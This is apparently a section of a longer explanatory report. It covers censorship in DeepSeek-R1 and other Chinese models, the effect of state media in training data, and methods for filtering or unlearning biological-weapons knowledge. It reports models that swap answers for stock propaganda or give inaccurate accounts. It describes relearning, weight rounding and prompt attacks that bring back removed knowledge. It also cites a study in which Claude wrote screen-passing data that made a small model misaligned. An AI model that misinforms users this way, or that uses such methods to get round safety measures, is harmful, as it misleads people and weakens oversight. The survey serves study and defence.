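DeepSeek-R1 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out its working before answering. DeepSeek published the weights in January 2025, so people can also run R1 outside the company's own service. Comparing its responses across these different ways of using it can show whether a block comes from DeepSeek's service or from the model.

### The app, the developer interface and the published weights

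By 27 January 2025, DeepSeek had the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, and Fortune (2025) reported that many people outside China were encountering Chinese censorship for the first time. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes tests in which the app avoided questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and deleted its own answers. A user on X who ran DeepSeek on a private computer found that it repeated official positions there too.

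The app's output filter runs on DeepSeek's servers, so it cannot delete answers from a private copy. But one user's experience is weak evidence about R1, because people who run "DeepSeek" at home may be using one of six much smaller models. The company trained these on R1's answers, a technique called *distillation*. The full model has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than most home computers can hold.

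Developers can also reach R1 through DeepSeek's API, which has a filter that seems to block few requests. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, submitted 646 sensitive topics to the API in February and March 2025. Four produced the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight an empty reply, so about 2 per cent got no answer. In the same period, DeepSeek's website blocked over a third of the 80 questions that Ablove and colleagues tried, but they had chosen those questions to provoke blocks.

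| Access route | DeepSeek's filters | What happened to sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Official app or website | Yes | Blocked questions, deleted answers, evasive or official-sounding replies |
| DeepSeek's developer interface | Yes | Few blocks; some answers strayed from the topic |
| R1's published weights | No | Official statements and occasional refusals |
| Smaller distilled models | No | Very few official statements or refusals in English |

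Without DeepSeek's filters, the error messages and deletions disappear, but the official statements and refusals remain. The last two rows of the table come from the most detailed study of R1's own behaviour.

### Ten thousand questions that R1 would not answer

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, wanted to separate what R1 alone withholds from what nearly every chatbot withholds, such as instructions for making weapons. They found one existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83 per cent of those as well. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese theme. The researchers therefore built their own set:

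1. They took 1,965 articles that had vanished from the Chinese internet and that China Digital Times, an independent news organisation, had archived. From these they drew up 96 sensitive topics.
2. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on the topics. The researchers also searched two collections of about 85 million posts each, from Twitter and Reddit, for questions that people had asked.
3. They discarded every question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B flagged as unsafe or harmful.
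4. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept only those for which it withheld an answer. This left about 10,030, all in English.

When R1 withheld an answer, it skipped its usual reasoning. In 97.3 per cent of these cases it gave a stock statement praising or defending China. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it responded that Taiwan had been part of China's "sacred territory since ancient times" and looked forward to reunification. It refused to answer in only the other 2.7 per cent, as when asked why Tiananmen Square matters historically, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the suppression.

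### How the selection shapes the numbers

The researchers discarded the questions that R1 answered, so R1 withheld an answer to all 10,030 that remained. The total therefore doesn't show how often R1 withholds answers.

GPT-4o wrote 1,164 of the original questions, and about 1,033 of these remain in the final set, where they make up 10.3 per cent. R1 must therefore have withheld answers to at least about 89 per cent of the questions GPT-4o wrote. This calculation does not give a rate for the questions from Twitter and Reddit, which make up the rest of the set.

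Naseh and colleagues also ran a fairer test, with 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics, not selected by how R1 responded to them. R1 withheld all 30 answers on 66 topics and more than 90 per cent on another 20. The lowest rate, 67 per cent, was for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that led to a famine. But the topics came from censored articles, so the near-total suppression in this test doesn't show how often someone who uses R1 for everyday questions would notice any.

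The selection also distorts the comparison between languages. Given GPT-4o's translations of the 10,030 questions, R1 withheld 99.6 per cent of its answers in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. These three figures can be compared with each other, but not with the 100 per cent for English, because the researchers selected questions for which R1 had withheld its answers in English. Selecting them in Farsi would have made the Farsi figure 100 per cent. R1 also chooses its words partly at random, so a second run in English might have produced some proper answers.

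DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, withheld far less. When the researchers put the same 10,030 questions to it through Microsoft's Azure, it gave a stock statement 12.9 per cent of the time and refused 0.5 per cent of the time. This comparison is also one-sided, because the set excluded any question that R1 answered but V3 would have declined. R1's high rates on the 2,880 unselected questions suggest that much of the gap is real, but a fair test would put those questions to V3 as well.

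The six distilled models withheld 0.3 per cent or less when Naseh and colleagues tested them in English, looking for stock statements and refusals. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* tested one of them, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen, and counted any answer with official framing. Human reviewers read 32 of its answers to accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese and judged 78 per cent to be propaganda. Distillation may therefore not have removed the suppression, though someone who tries a distilled model in English could easily conclude that it is uncensored.

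### Topics in the reasoning that are missing from the answer

In other cases R1 does write out its reasoning, and the suppression appears only when the answer departs from it. Qiu and colleagues looked for this in their 646 topics, which also came from China Digital Times. They asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They then calculated a score:

relevance = (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning) × 100

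If the topic were "Hask quarry bribery" and the reasoning contained all three words but the answer contained only "quarry", the score would be 33. A score of zero means the answer contained none of the topic words found in the reasoning.

R1 scored zero on 72 topics, or 11 per cent. Most of these concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. R1 did worst on topics about law, politics and history, and had no zero scores on those about technology and the environment.

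None of the 20 harmless topics used for comparison, such as the blockage of the Suez Canal, scored zero. The small sample makes this limited evidence that the suppression is specific to sensitive topics. If R1 dropped 11 per cent of all topics, sensitive or not, there would still be about a one in ten chance that none of the 20 would score zero. However, the sensitive topics also scored lower overall, and that difference was statistically significant.

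The topic words were already in the question, so finding them in the reasoning shows that R1 had identified the subject, but not that it had encoded any particular fact and then suppressed it. An answer can also discuss the topic without using those exact words, or repeat them without giving any substantive information.

In the second part of the audit, Qiu and colleagues tried to establish what R1 would otherwise have written by giving its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a prompt and treating V3's reply as the expected answer. On specific events, R1's answer left out the word "transparency" in 52 cases where the expected answer included it, and left out "policy" in 68. On broader themes, R1 used "innovation" more often than V3 in 49 cases and less often in 17. The researchers connect words like "innovation" to the vocabulary of the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper.

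This comparison is hard to interpret because V3 is a different model and was doing a different task. R1 normally writes its reasoning and answer as one continuous text, while V3 was given another model's reasoning and may well have commented on it. That could explain why "comment", "objective" and "dimension" were among the words most often missing from R1's answers. A closer test would compare several answers that R1 wrote from the same reasoning.

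The two studies also disagree about how often R1 reasons. Qiu and colleagues got visible reasoning on 634 of their 646 topics, whereas Naseh and colleagues got none for nearly all their questions in Chinese. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the earlier study used distilled models, but Naseh and colleagues tested those separately and found almost no suppression in them, so this cannot be the explanation. The studies worded their requests differently, and the version of R1 behind DeepSeek's interface may not have matched the published weights. Sending the same set of questions to both the interface and the published weights would show which of these mattered.

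### Censored training data or later training?

R1 could have learned to give official answers in two ways. Chinese websites carry a lot of official text and little about banned events, so a model trained on them may repeat the official account as it would anything else common in its training data. Or the developer may have added these replies later, through refusal training or something similar.

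R1's missing reasoning on subjects such as Taiwan is the best clue that it learned the suppression in later training. DeepSeek taught the model to reason at that stage, and ordinary web pages wouldn't teach it to stop reasoning about Taiwan. DeepSeek also built R1 and V3 from the same base model, so both had the same main training phase. If R1 does withhold much more than V3, later training is probably the cause.

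An experiment by Naseh and colleagues shows how little later training would be enough. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added a few Taiwan questions with R1's stock replies. They then tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan:

| Examples added | Type of reply | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stock statement | 82% |
| 10 | Refusal | 98.5% |
| 30 | Stock statement | 95.5% |

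The model's scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, but the behavior spread to other sensitive topics, and the model started to leave out its reasoning on some ordinary science questions. A developer could therefore install this kind of suppression with little effort, and another model might pick up some of it by accident if its training examples included R1's replies. The experiment does not show what DeepSeek did. Perplexity's "decensored" version of R1, covered in a later section, suggests that further training can also reverse the effect.

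A model can withhold knowledge that is still in its weights. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that GLM-Z1, another Chinese model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but declined questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. Gaps in its training data cannot explain these refusals, because it answered accurately on the same topics in English.

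Researchers can also look for traces of such behaviour inside a model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a second model to copy a suspect model's activations on about ten thousand everyday prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the copy fails, because the original model must be doing something there that the everyday prompts did not reveal. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 518 groups of prompts, only two of which concerned its suspected censorship. The method ranked these two well above chance, scoring 0.54 where a random order would score 0.16 and a perfect one 1. Measuring the mismatch in a different way gave only 0.30. The score alone does not show when Qwen acquired the behaviour. An auditor could narrow this down by using Qwen's own base model as the copy, because the two would share the same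 early training.

### Pan and Xu's comparison of nine models

In a broader comparison, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu tried to rule out explanations other than regulation. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. The questions covered events censored on social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

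In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

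Pan and Xu give two reasons why training data cannot explain the whole gap. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as expected if Chinese text were partly responsible, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not just worse at answering or more cautious about everything.

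The second comparison is good evidence against a general lack of skill or computing power as the cause. It is much weaker evidence against censored training data, because censors remove sensitive material and leave the rest, which would also produce a small gap on harmless questions and a large one on sensitive questions. The language comparison has a similar weakness, because what a model learns from Chinese text can affect its answers in English.

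Pan and Xu count a short answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". Their count therefore doesn't separate a model that never read about a dissident from one trained not to discuss that person. They also used developer interfaces, where an outside filter may have affected the answers.

ChatGLM refused much less than the later Chinese models. The version tested was from before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This fits the idea that regulation matters, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might also explain the difference. They say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the figures are also a poor guide to what people use now.

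Liu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by changing one detail of a request at a time. The Chinese models refused more often when a request concerned China. They also refused to help with organising people more often than with expressing an opinion, even for peaceful rallies in favour of the government. A model that had only absorbed praise for the government from its training data would be unlikely to refuse those. The pattern resembles Chinese social media censorship, which earlier research found to be stricter about collective action than about criticism. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know which stage of training produced it.

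American models can behave similarly with no Chinese regulator involved. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body, tested ten commercial models. On average they refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 per cent for freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. A model may refuse because such a flyer is illegal in China, applying a general caution about breaking the law even when the user is in Australia, where the Board ran its tests.

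### What state media in training data can do

The strongest evidence about training data comes from six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set, for passages that overlapped with about 730,000 news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found such passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent.

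Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The rest had spread elsewhere, so a developer could not remove this material just by excluding official sites. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic also completed distinctive phrases from state media between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the time, which suggests that their training data included the material.

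To test how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2, whose original training data contained little Chinese, further on scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects, or general Chinese web text. Each version then had the same standard training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but it was weaker.

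The researchers asked each version whether China is an autocracy after training on 64,000 documents. The original model and the one trained on general web text said it is. The version trained on unscripted state-controlled news denied it and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news called China "a democratic country", although nobody had trained any of these models to avoid the question.

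This is good evidence that state media can make a model's answers more favourable without any refusal training. The size of the effect in a commercial model is less clear. Text added at the end of training may have more influence than the same text mixed in from the start, and the researchers do not know how closely their method resembles what companies do. Media control also involves removing critical text, which the researchers did not test, so the results do not show how a model answers when its training data contains nothing about a banned event.

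The researchers compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which was which, picked GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time. In a wider comparison of 37 countries, models tended to be more favourable to a government in its country's own language where the press was less free. Osmonbekov notes that none of this shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models.

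In this study, an AI judge found GPT-4o's answers about China more favourable in Chinese than in English 84 per cent of the time, yet GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. State media in the training data can apparently shift a model's tone without making it refuse. R1's refusals and missing reasoning therefore probably came from later training. The wording of its stock statements could have come from either stage, or from both, if later training taught the model to repeat official text that was already in its training data.

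### How newer DeepSeek and Qwen models behave

The US government has tested later versions of R1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship among the risks of using DeepSeek's models. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate party narratives four times as often as American models. In a later NIST test, an updated R1 called R1-0528 agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking matched that figure in Chinese but agreed with only 7 per cent in English, so testing it only in English would have made it look much less censored than it was for Chinese speakers.

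The official tone has persisted. When the *Nature* team repeated some of its tests on current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models, in both languages.

Refusals are a different matter, at least for Qwen. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* put 16 pointed questions in Chinese to small models from three generations. An AI judge rated how closely the answers followed the party's account, from 1 for neutral to 5 for pure propaganda:

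| Model | Released | Refusals out of 16 | Average rating of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | February 2026 | 0 each | 5.00 |

All these models scored about 1 on similar questions about events in Western countries, such as the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio. Qwen3.5 would have had a perfect result on a test that counted only refusals.

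With 16 questions, each refusal changes the rate by more than 6 percentage points, so the rise and fall in refusals could be partly chance. Two of the Qwen3.5-9B responses counted as answers were short scripts that the AI judge regarded as refusals. The same paper shows how misleading a small test can be. With eight questions, one version of DeepSeek-V3 seemed to censor questions about China 75 percentage points more often than matching questions about the West, but with 32 questions the difference was −3 points.

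The high ratings for official framing are more reliable, because human reviewers also judged 94 per cent of Qwen2.5's Chinese answers to be propaganda. The larger study by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, found the same shift from refusals to official accounts in Qwen models that can read images. Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including Qwen3.8 Max, and found that the Chinese models tended to deflect political requests in Chinese but refuse them outright in English.

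## Removing biological-weapons knowledge from training data

DeepSeek-R1 was trained to avoid certain subjects, but such training usually leaves the knowledge in the weights. This is a serious problem for an open-weight model if the knowledge could help someone make a biological weapon, because anyone can download the model and recover the knowledge with further training. The developer can instead remove the subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. Training data can also have gaps the developer did not intend, such as those caused by censorship of the Chinese web or by websites that block AI crawlers.

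The most thorough public test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the open research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained models from scratch with and without text about biological threats, then tried to restore the missing knowledge.

### A word list, then a classifier

Reading hundreds of millions of documents with a good classifier is expensive, so the researchers used a word list to decide which ones needed a closer look:

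1. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on hazardous biology. "Pathogen" is a typical entry.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two. This cleared about 92 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored the rest. The filter discarded those above a threshold.

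The whole process took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors and added 0.83 per cent to the computing needed for training.

The researchers preferred over-blocking to under-blocking, so they set the classifier's threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter would have removed only 0.94 per cent of the main training documents, or about one in nine of those the word list had matched. Based on the classifier's scores, most of the matched documents were probably harmless.

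Filtering training data by a word list alone can affect some groups more than others. When Google built C4, a large collection of web pages, in 2019, it discarded every page containing any word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that this removed a great deal of harmless text by and about minorities. The list caught 42 per cent of documents that were probably in African American English, compared with about 6 per cent of those in white American English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also especially likely to be removed, including many with no sexual or offensive content. A list of biological terms would make the same kind of mistake, though it would affect different people, perhaps farmers and nurses.

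### What the filtered models did not know

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion formed a final phase with more scientific and instructional text. The researchers replaced the documents they removed, so every model trained on the same amount of text.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about topics close to dangerous ones, such as virology and the history of bioweapons. The questions themselves are harmless. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of them right, so the researchers made two harder versions. One leaves out every question that other models could guess from the options alone. In the other, the model rates each answer separately. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on either version.

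| Filter | Hazardous knowledge, options shown | Hazardous knowledge, answers rated separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

O'Brien and colleagues call the word list on its own their "strong" filter because it removes the most documents, 8.4 per cent in the main phase and 9.4 per cent in the final one. Adding the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed in that phase to 5 per cent. It also let the researchers replace the removed documents with biology text that had passed the classifier.

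All the filters lowered hazardous-knowledge scores to about chance on one version of the test and roughly halfway to chance on the other. The word list alone lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam, by 1.7 percentage points, while the setup with the classifier in the final phase lowered it by only 0.1. That setup's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading comprehension test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

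These models were weak even by 2025 standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, and they did not turn any of the models into chatbots. The results show that a filter can keep facts out of a model of this size, but they provide less evidence about whether a much more capable model could work out the same facts from ordinary biology.

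### How long the gap lasts under further training

The researchers attacked the models by training them on the hazardous-biology documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, extra training that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text. The filtered models were the most resistant in all but one comparison, and withstood more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had.

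The difference was even clearer with harmless training, which companies often do when they adapt open-weight models to their own documents. When the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking soon lost its effect, but the filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not change.

Ten thousand steps is still not much training, since the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, because WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. They did not publish the documents they removed, but most came from a public collection of web pages, where someone with enough expertise could look for them.

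The cause of the resistance is also uncertain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a much shorter attack of 293 steps on the same models. After it, the unfiltered model answered 68.9 per cent of the attack's training questions correctly and the filtered model 58.5 per cent. When some of the filtered model's weights were first rewritten in an equivalent form, which changed none of its answers, it reached 69.3 per cent after the attack. In this short attack, at least, the gap depended on how the weights were arranged as well as on what was missing from the training data.

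Filtering has a similar weakness in models of DNA. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left certain viral genomes out of its training data, but other researchers later improved some of its risky abilities by training it on those genomes. As *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the result does not show how much the filter achieved.

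### When the missing text comes back in the prompt

Someone may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. When the researchers put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well.

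Filtering removes facts from the training data but leaves the model able to read, so a search result can supply the missing facts. Developers could hardly remove that ability, because without it a chatbot couldn't answer questions about a user's own documents.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search tool could read the same pages without the model, so the model would add little. That is fair for a fact stated in one abstract, which is all their test measures. It is less reassuring for someone with no scientific training, who might need a model to explain and combine twenty papers.

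Circuit breaking did badly against further training but much better against this attack. Models trained with it struggled to answer even when given the abstract, so the two methods cover some of each other's weaknesses. But no model, including those with both protections, withstood an attack that combined further training with the abstract.

A company that runs its own model can control the search tool, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a library of sensitive papers only for trusted users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* adds that a model without the knowledge may be easier to monitor, because it has to reason through a dangerous task at length, which gives a classifier more text to catch. Neither safeguard is available when the model runs on someone's own computer, because the user chooses the search tool and there is no classifier.

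### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, though many pages are only partly about the forbidden subject. Models can learn from such short passages, as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did when it picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, examines whether it is better to remove only the words about the forbidden subject.

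The researchers' models were too small to contain much knowledge about weapons, so they removed medical knowledge instead and tried to keep biology. A document classifier marked 18 per cent of pages in their training data as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Discarding the pages would have lost the non-medical half. It would also have left medical tokens on many other pages, because 77 per cent of all pages contained at least one.

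Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. In the first, a medical word stays in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict it. In the second, a placeholder replaces the word in the input. The classifier that identifies these words uses the text on both sides of each one, because "virus" may refer to an infection or a computer program.

The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When trained with placeholders, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. Its scores on medical exam questions were close to chance. It did slightly worse in biology but not measurably worse in other subjects.

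Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for document filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, which are still far smaller than commercial models. A likely reason is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific material. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a subject from the few examples the filters miss.

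Starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. By then the model has presumably learned a good deal of medicine, and filtering later text does not remove it. The same result could help a developer who wants a second version for hospitals, because adding medicine at the end of training should cost far less than training another model from scratch.

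The words that teach a model the most about medicine aren't necessarily the ones about medicine. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates how much each token contributes to an ability. The researchers tested it by training one of O'Brien's filtered models on hazardous biology. Leaving out the most influential tenth of the tokens increased the model's error 21 times as much as leaving out a random tenth. The method is promising for choosing what to remove, but it requires training a model on the dangerous text first.

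### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model with no knowledge of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. They trained their largest models to decline health questions and answer general ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse noticeably more general questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

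Their explanation is that the model only has to detect unfamiliar words, which is easier than classifying a familiar subject as dangerous or safe. But the developer then has little control over how the model treats different questions within the missing subject. The filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, for example. If a developer removed all of virology, it might be hard to train the model to refuse questions about weapons while still giving sensible answers about vaccines.

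Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained without toxic text was not consistently harder to corrupt, probably because abuse requires no rare facts. A screen can also miss data that changes a model's behaviour. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues had Claude write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small model misaligned.

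### Unlearning: erased or only hidden?

Unlearning modifies a finished model, so a developer doesn't have to pay for another full training run. The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. RMU, a widely used alternative, pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards random values and penalizes changes to its activations on other text.

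After either treatment, the model may fail every question about the subject. Researchers have several ways to check whether it still has the knowledge.

One way to reveal knowledge that remains after unlearning is to change the wording. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found that methods that penalise particular sentences mostly suppressed only those sentences. Between 77 and 87 per cent of the resulting models still showed knowledge of the facts when tested with new phrasings.

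*Relearning* is a stricter test. In the version *RepSelect* (2026) describes, researchers divide the forgotten questions in half, train the model on one half and test it on the other. Suppose a model has unlearned everything about Venstrom. If a reminder that Venstrom resigned in 1998 also brings back the name of the newspaper that reported the bribe, the name must still have been in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading methods allowed more than 88 per cent of the lost knowledge to return. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), even a small amount of unrelated training restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU.

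Compressing a model is sometimes enough to restore unlearned knowledge. People often round the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Unlearning tends to change the weights only slightly, and *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) explains that rounding can erase these small changes and bring back much of the knowledge. Rounding also affects a model's other answers, so *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) counts a gain as recovered knowledge only if answers to comparable control questions changed less.

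*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder to turn a model's activations at each layer back into text. It concluded that current methods mostly stop the model from using the knowledge when it writes, but leave the knowledge in its activations.

These tests can disagree. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that RMU left 0.08 bits of measurable information in a Llama model, compared with 0.41 for a gradient-based method. By that measure, RMU comes close to real erasure. But in Rathi and Radford's relearning test, a model treated with RMU needed one-thirteenth as much training to recover the knowledge as one trained with placeholders. A low measurement of the information left in a model is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge will not return.

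### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

Unlearning has improved, at least against small attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a method that kept a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP-Bio at 26 per cent, almost exactly chance, after three rounds of relearning. The score rose to 36 per cent when the model had 60 examples to relearn from. This attack was far weaker than that of O'Brien and colleagues, which used 10,000 steps.

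Another option is to distill a new model from one that has already unlearned the subject. The new model does not copy the old one's weights, so it should not inherit any knowledge still hidden in them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares distilled models with models that never trained on the subject, and Rathi and Radford report that the two match in performance. The models in these experiments had at most 500 million parameters.

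The best results come from combining filtering and unlearning while the model is still in training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical documents. The table shows how much medical text each version of their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

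| Method | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The advantage of the combined method over filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, with little damage to general ability. But the attack on the largest model still needed only 2 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the text that the model originally trained on. With filtering, it needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That is too little text to teach medicine, so the model was probably learning the style of medical papers as well as their content. On medical questions, which depend less on style, the combined method performed about as well as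 token filtering after a longer attack.

All these methods produce a model that lacks knowledge of the subject, whoever is using it. Roland and colleagues tried to make that knowledge available to selected users. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of weights for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, the virology weights always update, while the shared weights update only some of the time. The developer can then switch off the virology weights for the public and leave them on for a vetted laboratory.

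In models with 800 million parameters, switching off a group of weights worked about as well as filtering, including against a limited relearning attack that mostly reversed an unlearning method. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, GRAM suppressed sensitive knowledge much better than filtering. On the sensitive subjects, the filtered model performed as well as an ordinary model does after 85 per cent of its training, compared with 60 per cent for GRAM. This matters because no developer can label every sensitive page correctly. Before an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive weights, or users could switch them on.

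### What AI companies say they filter

By August 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted that none of them had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter worked. OpenAI gave one of the more specific statements about gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released that month. It said it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular, reusing filters from GPT-4o.

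Anthropic has published the most detailed experiment by a company, though it did not involve a product. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They found no significant loss in other subjects, but did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

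The experiment by Chen and colleagues also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions sorted artificial test documents better than the other classifiers they compared. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filtering at all. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents. Adding a list of dangerous names to the filter made no consistent difference.

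Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each training run produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Anthropic helped to develop GRAM but has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be so closely tied to ordinary science that no method can separate the two.

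## Search tools: Grok's order to ignore sources and websites that block AI

A search tool can retrieve a fact that the developer filtered out of the training data. An operator who wants to keep that fact out of the model's answers therefore also has to control the search, either by excluding pages or by telling the model to disregard them. Website owners can also try to block chatbots from their pages.

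### The line in Grok's instructions

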